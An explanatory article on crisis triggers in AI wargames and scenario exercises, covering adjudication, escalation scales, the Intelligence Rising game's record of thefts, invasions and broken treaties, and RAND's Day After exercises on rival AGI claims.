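# Crisis triggers in AI wargames and scenario exercises

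## How a crisis exercise is built and what counts as a trigger

In a crisis exercise, people play leaders facing a hypothetical conflict, and the organisers record what they decide. Armed forces have done this for two centuries. More recently, think tanks, universities and AI researchers have used the method to study advanced AI, with crises such as the theft of a company's most capable model, an announcement that AI now does most of a laboratory's research, or a Chinese blockade, seizure or invasion of Taiwan. Much of the interest is in what players do right after the event and whether the crisis ends in force.

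A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and then face the consequences. Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, requires that the players' decisions change the sequence of events and that the events in turn affect the decisions. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) adopts his definition. The subject need not be war, and *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) also counts political crises, disaster responses and technology problems.

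A tabletop exercise is shorter than a wargame and based on discussion. Participants hear a description of a crisis and talk through how they would respond. One facilitator can often run it, whereas a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan, according to Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. The two formats can overlap. Intelligence Rising, the same researchers' game about an AI race, is called a tabletop exercise although it has turns, secret orders and consequences.

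A written scenario is a story or timeline in which an author, rather than players, decides what every side does. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the US think tank RAND Corporation, helped pioneer the method in the 1960s. Planners use it to prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely.

### One turn of play

A run, in which one group of participants plays an exercise once, opens with a briefing on the players' roles, their goals and the state of the world. Hogan and Brennen print a briefing for a game about two fictional neighbours, Azuristan, which has ten nuclear weapons, and Crimsonia, which has eight. Most people in the Azuristani province of Tyriana are ethnic Crimsonians. Then Tyriana declares independence, and its leaders ask Crimsonia to defend them.

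Each side now makes its move, the action a player or team chooses, without seeing the other's. Azuristan's president opens talks, offers the province money and strengthens the border. Crimsonia's premier backs Tyriana's independence, proposes mediation and tries to avoid provocative deployments. The next step is adjudication, or deciding what results from these moves, which is usually done by the people running the exercise, called the control team or white cell. In the printed turn, a month passes, the talks begin, several Tyrianan leaders unexpectedly defect to Azuristan, and foreign governments threaten sanctions if the talks fail. The next turn starts from this situation. Language models filled every role in this game, but groups of people play the same way.

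No player ordered those defections. They came out of adjudication, and wargamers call such outside developments "nature". Designers can also prepare an event in advance, called an inject, and introduce it during play regardless of what the players have done. HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise on AI accidents, consists almost entirely of such events. A group draws a random incident, then a series of random injects, and responds to each. In one run, a company's chess robot has fractured the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The player, again a language model, promises an apology, an investigation and open communication with everyone concerned. In the next inject, which was drawn at random and so did not depend on that promise, the company's employees are furious about the lack of transparency.

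The results of an exercise depend partly on how much freedom the adjudicator has. In Kriegsspiel, the military game of the 1820s, tables and dice determined what a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires relied on judgement because the rules were too slow. Wargamers still distinguish rigid adjudication, by fixed rules, from free adjudication, by judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a result that the adjudicator may overrule. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much rulings vary, using 378 scripted player actions from nine games. The die rolls stayed fixed, and AI judges set or adjusted the number each roll had to reach. When the same judge ruled a second time, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes flipped between success and failure under semi-rigid adjudication, and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. One published finding from the exercise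 rested on only 15 rulings, and every repeat changed how often it appeared.

This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and human umpires may be more or less consistent than its AI judges. Still, it quantifies an old complaint by the wargame analyst Stephen Downes-Martin, whom Epstein cites, that the adjudicator is the dominant player rather than a neutral controller. If a war breaks out because an umpire ruled one raid a success, the war may be a design artifact, meaning that it resulted from the rules, script, setting or choice of players rather than from the situation itself.

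### Triggers, escalation and how observers record them

A trigger is a discrete, datable event after which players take or recommend more coercive or violent steps than before. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, for example from spying to sabotage to military force. A trigger need not cause the escalation that follows it, since players who strike in the week after a theft may have been about to strike anyway.

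The most famous scale for measuring escalation is Kahn's ladder, from his book *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs in seven groups, from "subcrisis maneuvering" up to "civilian central wars", separated by six thresholds at which the character of the conflict changes sharply. On rung 1 a state establishes that there is a crisis, and rung 2 consists of political, economic and diplomatic gestures. Nuclear weapons first come into use at rung 15, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using them from there on. Rung 44 is "spasm or insensate war". Kahn wanted to show that leaders could stop on the way up, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books described his scale as "a ladder, not an elevator". Kahn also warned against treating it as a rigid template for every crisis, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022).

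The warning applies fairly strongly to AI. Kahn had no rung for copying software, and it is hard to say where one would go. Rivals spy on each other all the time, which suggests a place near the bottom. But Kahn's eight measures of how far an escalation has gone, reproduced on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), include the damage done, the scale of the violence, and the threat intended or perceived. The theft of a model would score almost nothing on damage and violence but could score very high on perceived threat.

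Another approach is to score every action. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, gave their players a list of 27 possible actions and sorted these into six grades of severity. An action of grade *x* scores 2^*x* − 4:

| Grade | Kind of action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | De-escalation | −2 |
| 2 | Status quo | 0 |
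| 3 | Posturing | 4 |
| 4 | Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| 5 | Violent escalation | 28 |
| 6 | Nuclear escalation | 60 |

An analyst can add up the weights of each country's actions every turn, average the totals over the countries, and plot the result to compare runs. But the weights are a judgement. On this scale one nuclear strike counts the same as fifteen acts of posturing, and an analyst who sees only the total cannot tell them apart. Rivera and colleagues therefore also computed their results with two other sets of weights.

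A note-taker's summary is the simplest kind of record. It can preserve the players' reasons, which a score omits, but the note-taker has to decide which event "led to" which, often from memory after the run. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had a form for these summaries and completed it for 17 of 43 games.

### Why a single event matters when progress is gradual

AI capability may well rise smoothly, without a sudden jump that would give a government worried about a rival's growing lead an obvious moment to act. Attacking would bring the government large and immediate harm, while waiting one more month would bring little. Waiting therefore looks better on any given day, even to a government that would have attacked if the whole year's change had come at once.

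A theft or an announcement can serve as a trigger because it has a date, allies and voters can see it, and a leader has to say something about it by the evening. It can also sharply change a government's estimate of its capability gap with a rival overnight, even though the technology has not advanced. An automation milestone, a claimed or observed point at which AI does a stated share of AI research or reaches human-level ability, can have the same effect even if that share has risen gradually for two years.

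It is unclear how much this explains. Fear can build up without any event, and a government that has already decided to act may use the next incident as a pretext. The format of an exercise also favours events, because players have only a few hours, play proceeds in turns, and designers need to give players something to respond to. Even a game about steady progress has to divide it into steps, as Intelligence Rising does by advancing AI capability through a sequence of levels. Crises in exercises so often depend on a single event partly because of this format, and only partly because real crises work that way.

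### Three ways a stolen model enters an exercise

Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a trained model's numerical parameters (its weights), which gives the thief a working copy of the model. Designers can inject a theft into an exercise, players can choose to commit one, or an author can write one into a scenario. The same theft supports quite different conclusions in each case.

Suppose the designers write a theft into the exercise, and on the second turn the control team tells the American players that Chinese intelligence has copied the best American model. RAND's Day After exercises, in which a group debates the US response to a crisis that the designers wrote, introduce events in much the same way. The theft occurs in every run, so its frequency means nothing. If the American players order cyberattacks on Chinese data centres in seven of ten runs, that is useful evidence of what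 such players do after a theft, and a good record of the debate will show their reasons. But it doesn't yet show whether the theft made the attacks more likely, because the same players might have ordered them in six or seven runs without any theft if the briefing had described a desperate race. Finding out would require comparison runs without the theft.

Hogan and Brennen ran their Tyriana crisis 60 times, and the province seceded every time. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, in 4 of 20 when only Azuristan's leader did, and in 14 of 20 when both would accept a war. Because every run included the secession, it cannot explain these differences, and its own effect cannot be measured. Rivera and colleagues did include runs with no opening event. In those runs, agents using GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI offered in 2023,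 averaged an escalation score of 20.9, compared with 21.9 after an invasion and 17.8 after a cyberattack, with a margin of about three points either way. An analyst who had seen only the invasion runs would very likely have blamed the invasion for escalation that was about as high without it.

In other exercises, the players choose whether a theft happens. The Chinese team writes on its order sheet that it will steal the weights, and the adjudicator rules on whether it succeeds. The frequency of theft is informative in this design. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the things Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw most often in Intelligence Rising, where teams write their own policy actions. But the frequency also depends on what a team must give up to attempt a theft under the rules, what counts as winning, and how often the adjudicator lets a theft succeed. What follows a theft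 is harder to interpret than when the theft is injected, because teams that steal are probably bolder than teams that do not, and they may already be facing a rival who has alarmed them. If war is more common in the runs with a theft, boldness could have produced both.

When an author writes the theft, the same person invents the thief's decision and the victim's reply, so there is no frequency to count and no decision to observe. A reader gets a proposed mechanism (the copy closes the gap, the victim considers a strike before the thief can build on it) and can check each link. This can be very useful, since an author with months to think may notice links that a roomful of players would miss in an afternoon. It is also easy to overrate, because a story of ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening as written.

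These categories overlap in real exercises, and for a theft the overlap matters most at discovery. A team may choose to steal, but its rival can respond only after finding out, and the control team often decides when that happens. When it does, the organisers have supplied the trigger even though a player chose the theft.

### Which games can support a claim about causes

Elizabeth Bartels, in a 2020 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, divided policy games into four types. Hogan and Brennen describe the division as a two-by-two grid, based on whether a game serves to understand a problem or to address it, and whether the research is at an early or a mature stage. The four types apply to the stolen model as follows.

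| Type | Place in the scheme | What the designers are after | With a stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Understand, early | Experts' mental models of how a problem works and may evolve | Specialists map who would detect a theft and whom they would tell |
| Alternative conditions | Understand, mature | How decisions differ when conditions differ | Some groups face a theft, and others play the same game without one |
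| Innovation | Address, early | Options that break with current policy | Players look for replies other than sanctions or a strike |
| Evaluation | Address, mature | A judgement of players' actions against a standard | Assessors check whether a response kept the conflict below the use of force |

Only the alternative-conditions game is built to support a claim that an event caused escalation. An evaluation game can show that a team met the standard, but without a comparison it cannot show that the team's plan was the reason. System exploration and innovation games produce ideas for others to test. Sponsors often fail to settle which type they are paying for, and the choice affects what they learn. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to yield areas for further analysis, while focused ones yield specific hypotheses.

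The Hoover Institution, which keeps an archive of wargames, maintains that wargames cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can show why and how an outcome came about. That is right if "why" means the reasons players gave and the path they took. To show that the war would not have happened without the theft, designers need to run the game both with and without the theft, keeping the briefing, rules, adjudicator and type of player the same, and preferably assigning groups to the two versions at random. Even then, the finding applies only within the game and to the people who played it.

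They also need a fair number of runs, because a large difference between a few groups can arise by chance. Suppose five groups play with the theft and five without, and three of the first five order a strike while one of the others does. If the theft made no difference and the same four groups would have struck regardless, assigning the ten groups at random would still put three or more of those four on the theft side about one time in four.

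## What sets off conflict in the game Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, four teams race to build an AI system that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. The players choose most of the thefts, attacks and invasions, so the frequency of these events is informative. The designers have published an account of 43 games, including the events that tended to come before conflict. But they also wrote the rules and judged the players' moves, and several rules reward an attack, particularly late in the game.

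In 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) first tried the exercise that grew into Intelligence Rising. For two years it had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and actions, and the facilitator told them the results. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) reported on more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, and found patterns hard to identify because the scenarios varied so much. A five-day workshop in 2019 produced the first complete structured version, and testing of an online version began in 2020.

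CSER's page on *Intelligence Rising* describes the game as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say its main purpose is teaching, although they think it helps people explore plausible futures too. The game was not designed to test whether a particular event causes a war.

### How a game works

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies, usually one American (Alphabet or Microsoft) and one Chinese (Tencent or Baidu). Extra players can add another company, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game lasts four to five hours. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of introductory slides for players, describes four to six rounds of about 30 minutes, each representing two years.

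In each round, the teams negotiate and then commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's. A team takes two policy actions, at least one of them in public, and these can be almost anything, such as a law, a treaty, a hack or a blockade. It also assigns its AI researchers, called "talent", to projects. The facilitator then resolves everyone's moves at once and handles the secret ones in private.

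Each team acts by drawing on its scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. If an action needs only one success, it works a third of the time with one die and about 70 per cent of the time with three.

Research follows a technology tree, in which earlier advances unlock later ones. In the online version, one branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Advances also raise scores. On the players' slides, a general language model adds one to talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one to budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. The fourth and highest level leads to either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or comprehensive AI services (CAIS). AGI in this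 game means an agent that pursues goals, while CAIS is a broad set of specialised services that does comparable work without a single agent in charge.

A team wins by safely building either final system, or by leading the next-highest team by three points in any of the four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if someone deploys an unsafe final system or if a shared score for global stability reaches zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10. New AI products create "concerns", such as disinformation or mass unemployment, which lower stability unless somebody deals with them. In one example from the 43-game study, stability fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

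When a team deploys a final system, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the last turn. Each rolls separately, and one failure leads to a bad ending for all of them. If each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe only 49 per cent of the time. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed over imminent safety concerns, although many players were familiar with AI risk from their backgrounds.

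### The evidence from 43 games

The study covers almost 200 hours of games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025. Its evidence is the recollections of three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the study. Each listed recurring storylines, which the three then sorted into groups in a session led by the fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games.

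Saeri refreshed the facilitators' memories with forms they had completed after 17 of the games. The forms asked them to rate how strongly eleven themes had featured, including espionage and military threats. The study does not report tallies of these ratings and instead describes frequency with phrases such as "often" and "quite a few". The three facilitators had also been swapping experiences for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers. They acknowledge that as designers and facilitators they pushed the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

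The players were not a cross-section of policymakers either. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online, and seven in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. Five were at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. In at least 25 games, most players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. The clients included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups, but the published breakdown has no category for governments. Officials have played at other times, and an article from Google DeepMind on The Living Library mentions more than 250 participants "from governments, tech firms, think tanks and beyond".

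Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate study of how the game affects its players, based on surveys and interviews. It does not appear to have been published, so almost everything known about why players attacked comes from the people who ran the game.

Their account includes five events that matter for conflict:

| Event | Frequency in the study's words | Who brings it about |
|---|---|---|
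| Theft of model weights or research secrets | "One of the most common things seen in all games" | A team orders it, and dice decide whether it works |
| A rival close to the final system | The runner-up attacks "in quite a few games" | A team's research, sometimes helped by a breakthrough that the facilitator announces |
| Chinese seizure of Taiwan's chip plants | "Around a third of the most recent games" | The Chinese team |
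| Cheating on an AI treaty | "Common", in "the few games" that had a treaty | A team, after a private question from the facilitator |
| A US election that brings in a new party | An election every two turns, and a change from Democrat to Republican is "usually very disruptive" | The rules fix the date, and dice help decide the winner |

### Theft is common, and war after theft is much less so

Teams in Intelligence Rising often choose to steal from each other, whereas AI 2027, a written scenario from 2025, scripts China's theft of the leading American model. Early in a game, governments and companies use cyber power to copy or sabotage each other's research. Some states use older methods, such as bribing a rival company's employees. By the late game, one bloc often leads in cyber power while the other leads in AI research, so the first can steal what the second has built. An ally can help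 the defender close the gap in cyber power, but the thief may still succeed with a lucky roll.

A successful theft on the last turn may set off cyber or military attacks, push the blocs into negotiations, or draw no response. If nobody responds, both blocs deploy a final system, which is also dangerous because there are then two safety rolls instead of one.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless call poor security that leads to such thefts one of the most likely catalysts of a full conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. This is their judgement, as they never say how many thefts were followed by war. They say players used nuclear weapons in only a few games, so if theft is as common as they report, most thefts cannot have ended in nuclear war. The games are much stronger evidence that rivals will steal than that theft starts wars.

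The rules make theft attractive. It takes one of a team's two policy actions, the team can keep it secret, and a success can bring in research that took a rival several turns. The cyber power it requires is also useful in itself, because a lead of three points wins the game. Real espionage is probably worthwhile too, so I would not dismiss the frequency of theft in the game as a product of the rules.

 

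Players were often shocked to learn late in the game that a theft had undone hours of successful work. The facilitator has some control over when players find out, whereas a real victim might learn of a theft years earlier, or never.

### The runner-up attacks

A rival nearing the final system is more closely linked to violence. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching it. These blocs form along national lines even though the companies are separate teams. The Chinese government and company often sit at one table and act together, while American companies work with Washington but deceive it more often. In one of the study's examples, China and Tencent learn through published research or espionage that Alphabet is pursuing the final system, and they launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or position themselves to steal it.

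Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw China resort to physical force more often when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. But careful safety work did not reliably prevent an attack, since a state that is behind may fear a safe AI system that obeys its rival as much as an unsafe one. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because such a state started a conflict to keep its rival's values from permanently dominating the world.

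The facilitators say running these games has made them significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They now consider it critical that the two sides agree in advance to respect each other's autonomy, whichever side finishes first.

The victory conditions could produce much of this behaviour by themselves. The authors describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. The clearest example is the rule about leading by three points. Suppose the American team has 6 points of cyber power, the Chinese team has 4, and nobody else has more than 3. The Americans can reach the required lead by gaining a point or by destroying one of China's, so under this rule, damaging a rival helps as much as growing. The lead has to last a full turn, which gives the other teams one turn to break it.

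The race to the final system poses a similar problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, and that an attack would give the runner-up a 10 per cent chance of winning but cut the world's chance of a good outcome to 30 per cent. A runner-up who cares only about winning should attack, since they cannot win by waiting, but a president with a population to protect has a strong reason to wait.

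Players are supposed to think like the president, and many worry about AI catastrophe in real life, which should make them more careful than someone who just wants to win. But the same worry may convince them that the final system decides everything, which would make an attack look more reasonable. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

The facilitator can also make the crisis happen sooner. Sometimes a team makes the last research breakthrough before the final system, and sometimes the facilitator introduces it as an independent discovery. In the second case, the trigger is at least partly an inject. The study does not separate the two cases.

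### Taiwan and the price of chips

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its largest chip manufacturer is TSMC. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main motive for China's actions towards the island, and the Chinese military invaded to take TSMC's plants. The Chinese team decides whether to invade in Intelligence Rising, whereas the designers order the invasion in many military wargames about Taiwan. The number of invasions is unknown because the study does not include the number of "most recent" games.

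Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Taiwan as "not determinative", meaning that it rarely decided the outcome of the game. Losing Taiwan's chip plants set American and other Western companies back significantly, but it slowed AI progress without stopping it. In one example, a Chinese blockade leads to an American response that lowers global stability, and the escalation goes no further. An invasion is a very serious escalation whether or not it changes who builds the final system first.

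The game scores an invasion as a change in stability, research capacity and perhaps hard power, and players don't have to account for the dead. The designers also added computing resources as a game mechanic after a participant asked for it, which gives the Chinese team something more definite to gain from invading. The facilitator also has to decide whether captured plants could resume production.

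The facilitator can also suggest the invasion. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator may well have been right, but a Chinese team that hears this learns that the person ruling on its moves considers invasion a natural response, so if it then invades, the idea did not come entirely from the team.

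### Broken treaties

Players agreed to slow down or to develop the final system jointly in only a few games, and cheating was common in those. Hasty agreements near the end were especially fragile, and defections from them often led to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes.

After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it will comply or try to defect, and tells it how easy defection would be given the effort the teams have put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defects. The procedure matters a great deal because it presents cheating as one of two options, even to players who had not been thinking about it.

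These treaties can fail in most games even if each of the four teams usually keeps its word. If each team had an 80 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, at least one would defect in 59 per cent of games. That rate would still be a serious problem for a real four-party treaty if one defection could ruin it.

Another rule discourages slowing down. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team must assign all its researchers every turn, though it can assign them to safety projects. Avin and colleagues had already noticed in the early games that players nearly always kept putting everything they could spare into more advanced technology, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved destabilising.

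Some agreements also lasted in the early games. Players cooperated more easily when they started early or recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology nearing completion or a major accident. An alarming event can therefore reduce conflict as well as cause it. In the later study, the best outcomes followed early recognition of the problem, strict verification and years of building trust.

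### Elections, and who plays the president

The American team faces an election every two turns, a scheduled inject that no player can avoid. A dice roll decides the result, adjusted for factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that such changes tended to end badly for the world.

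An election can remove an agreement that was holding back an attack, but it does not by itself count as a trigger, since a new government may only change its policy. The study does not describe the effect of a change of government in the other direction, so it is unclear whether the party matters or whether any change would have the same effect.

After the roll, the same people who spent two turns building a strategy have to play a president from the other party. The facilitators found that even US citizens were not good at making this switch quickly, and that the size of the disruption typically depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Some of this variation probably reflects real uncertainty about what such a president would do, but some may come from players who think a change of party calls for a dramatic break.

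The facilitators describe China as typically more responsible and predictable than the United States in these games. The study mentions no scheduled change of Chinese leadership, so the rules interrupt only the US government. The Chinese leaders were mostly played by Americans and Europeans, who felt much more comfortable in Western roles. The facilitators could not tell whether players who felt confident in a role also played it accurately.

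Two of the more alarming findings are a Chinese attack on an American laboratory and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Both are weakened because they depend on what a player thinks the Chinese government would do, and that player has often had little practice at thinking from its perspective. Company roles have a similar problem, since Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about but not of what the head of an AI laboratory cares about.

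### Fast progress and a known last turn

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality. They wanted players to take rapid change seriously, and a short timeline also kept the political setting familiar. Avin and colleagues listed the faster pace as a limitation and said they chose it partly to make the game more engaging and dramatic. By 2024, the facilitators thought their sped-up timeline had turned out surprisingly accurate.

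Even if the game gets the speed of AI about right, its governments move very slowly by comparison. A team gets two policy actions for two years, while a real administration can work on a treaty, a budget and a military deployment in the same week. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Their finding that governments were slow and stability usually fell therefore partly reflects that design. A team that runs out of time for diplomacy may turn to force because it takes only one action.

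Players also have an incentive to attack at the end of the game. They know that there will be four to six rounds and that the session will finish in the afternoon. An attack on the last turn carries little risk of punishment because the victim has no turn left in which to respond.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose an attack gains a team 4 points, and retaliation would cost it 6 points if play continues. If *q* is the chance that play continues, the attack is worth

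4 − 6*q*.

In the middle of the game, another turn is certain to follow, so attacking loses 2 points. On the last turn, the same attack gains 4 points because no turn follows. Attacking gains points on average once the chance of another turn falls below two-thirds.

Hiding the exact end of the game helps less than one might expect. Suppose that games of four, five and six rounds are equally likely and that players know this:

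| Round | Chance that play continues | Value of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | +4 |

An attack is now worthwhile from round five, although the players in that round do not know whether it is the last. The incentive to attack can also spread to earlier rounds. A team that expects its rival to attack in the final round has less reason to hold back in the round before, because restraint will not prevent the attack.

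The 43 games fit this account. Military power seldom played a major role before the endgame, and treaties often collapsed in the closing minutes. But late in the game, AI is also at its most powerful, the gaps between teams may be widest, and the final system is within reach. A real crisis might become more dangerous at that stage for the same reasons, even if nobody knew when it would end. The study did not compare versions of the game with different endings, so it cannot show how much of the late violence comes from players knowing the game is about to end.

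### Could a real race have a last turn?

The best argument that the first final system could set off conflict is based on the advantage it would give its owner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it would probably give a state a decisive strategic advantage, or at least that other states would believe so. A country that expects to be permanently at its rival's mercy after deployment would see the weeks before it as its last chance to act, largely regardless of whether that expectation was correct.

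Nobody can retaliate against an attack on the last turn of the game, because the session then ends. In a real race, the leader could still hit back on the day of the attack, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The runner-up would attack because waiting had become worse, even though attacking was still risky.

With the same invented numbers but certain retaliation, an attack is worth 4 − 6 = −2. In an ordinary year, the runner-up does better by waiting, which is worth 0. Now suppose that the leader is about to deploy, that the runner-up would lose 10 points if deployment led to domination, and that an attack would certainly prevent it. If the runner-up puts the chance of domination at 30 per cent, waiting is worth −3, so it does better by attacking. The same is true for any chance above 20 per cent.

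Each of those assumptions could fail. Deployment might be gradual, with no recognisable last chance to attack. An attack might delay the leader by only a few months, or miss a copy of the model in another data centre. The runner-up might believe that its nuclear weapons would still protect it after deployment, or that it could catch up later. If any of these is true, waiting looks better to the runner-up, and it is under less pressure to act before a final moment than a player in the game is.

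The facilitators favour an agreement on autonomy, which would change the same calculation by making it less harmful to come second. If the runner-up believed the leader's promise and put the chance of domination at 10 per cent, waiting would be worth −1, which is better than attacking. But the leader might break its promise once it had the system. The facilitators think that a credible promise would need technical safeguards built into the AI and inspections to confirm them, and that this would require unprecedented cooperation on national security technology.

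## RAND's Day After exercises on a rival's breakthrough and an unexplained attack

In RAND's Day After exercises, the designers write the crisis and the players only advise the president on how to respond, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising choose their own thefts and invasions. The useful evidence from the RAND exercises is therefore the players' advice, especially where players disagree after hearing the same briefing.

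### Two hours as the president's advisers

Ten to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on what has happened, and the members ask questions. They then debate their aims and the options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.

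In the second turn, another briefing updates the scenario, usually with worse news, and the committee starts again. At the end, the facilitator asks the members to reassess their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what might have prevented it. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the format. It describes the role-play as light. A player acting as Treasury secretary, for example, represents the department's interests but can depart from them, and doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held the job. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

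RAND had used the Day After method to study the spread of nuclear weapons before its researchers applied it to attacks on information systems in 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes the scenario, a conflict set around 2000 in which the United States and its allies face Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia. The researchers ran the exercise six times in five months, revising it as they went and using each run to refine their ideas about a new kind of conflict.

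The AI series is much larger. Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind it, wrote in autumn 2025 that the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages 13 or 14 players. By August 2026, RAND's page on its *"Day After" AGI Games* put the total at "hundreds" of simulations. The reports on single scenarios cover only six runs of Two Moonshots, four of Robot Insurgency and ten of Viral Uplift. Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

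Smith and colleagues think the effects of advanced AI are too uncertain for Washington to deal with mainly in advance, so they expect policy to develop through responses to crises and incidents. They therefore open every scenario with an acute crisis. This is a reasonable way to plan, but the exercises cannot be evidence that sudden events matter more than gradual change, because the designers assumed this before anyone played.

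### A plan in Beijing and a claim in America

Two Moonshots begins with an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company asks the government for direct support because its AI has passed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises the six runs.

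Both injects leave the committee unsure of the technical facts. China has a plan, a budget and a deadline. The American company has a test result, but it also wants government help, so it has a reason to overstate the result. Participants therefore wanted to know whether China's timetable was believable and whether the company was right. They thought the government needed people who could answer such questions about both domestic and foreign AI.

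Girven describes the opening a little differently, as an announcement by China. That difference could matter in a real crisis, because an announcement would force the president to respond in public. If only US intelligence knew, the president could wait but would have to wonder whether the source was reliable.

Participants drew opposite conclusions from the same briefings, in large part because they disagreed about first-mover advantage, the idea that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lead that others can't easily reverse. Those who believed in it advocated a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable, including in a crisis.

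Participants also disagreed about how much time the president had left. The answer depended on what they meant by AGI, so two advisers could agree on what the company had built and still disagree about the timing. Smith and colleagues mention one definition on which AGI can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, and others that emphasise a system's ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. A rival whose AI was equivalent to millions of tireless but ordinary analysts would probably need months or years to turn it into military power, whereas a rival whose system was improving every day might be out of reach within weeks.

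Some participants worried more about falling behind China than about AI threatening humanity, and they recommended holding back China's progress or speeding up America's. Others put the safety risks first and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China that would protect people in the long term.

So the same injects led to both aggressive and cooperative advice. On this evidence, a claim of AGI is a trigger only for people who already hold certain beliefs about what AGI is and what it does for its owner. Predd and colleagues do not say how many participants took each side, so it is unclear whether a typical committee would have leaned towards confrontation.

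It is also unclear how far participants' beliefs produced their advice. Someone who has favoured a hard line on China for 20 years may find a lasting first-mover advantage plausible because it supports that policy. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable lead. A future exercise could test the effect of such an assessment by giving some groups an official finding that the lead would last and others one that it would not. If their advice then differed, their beliefs about the lead would be the likely reason.

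Many recommendations stopped short of confrontation. Participants often advocated more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. None of these measures would affect China directly, but if the Chinese government learned of them, it might react much as the committee reacted to the $200 billion programme.

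That possibility matters most in the second turn, when an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. China is then the runner-up, and in Intelligence Rising the runner-up often attacked. No participant in Two Moonshots is assigned to decide what China does. Participants discuss American fears of a Chinese lead at length, but they can only guess how China would react to an American lead.

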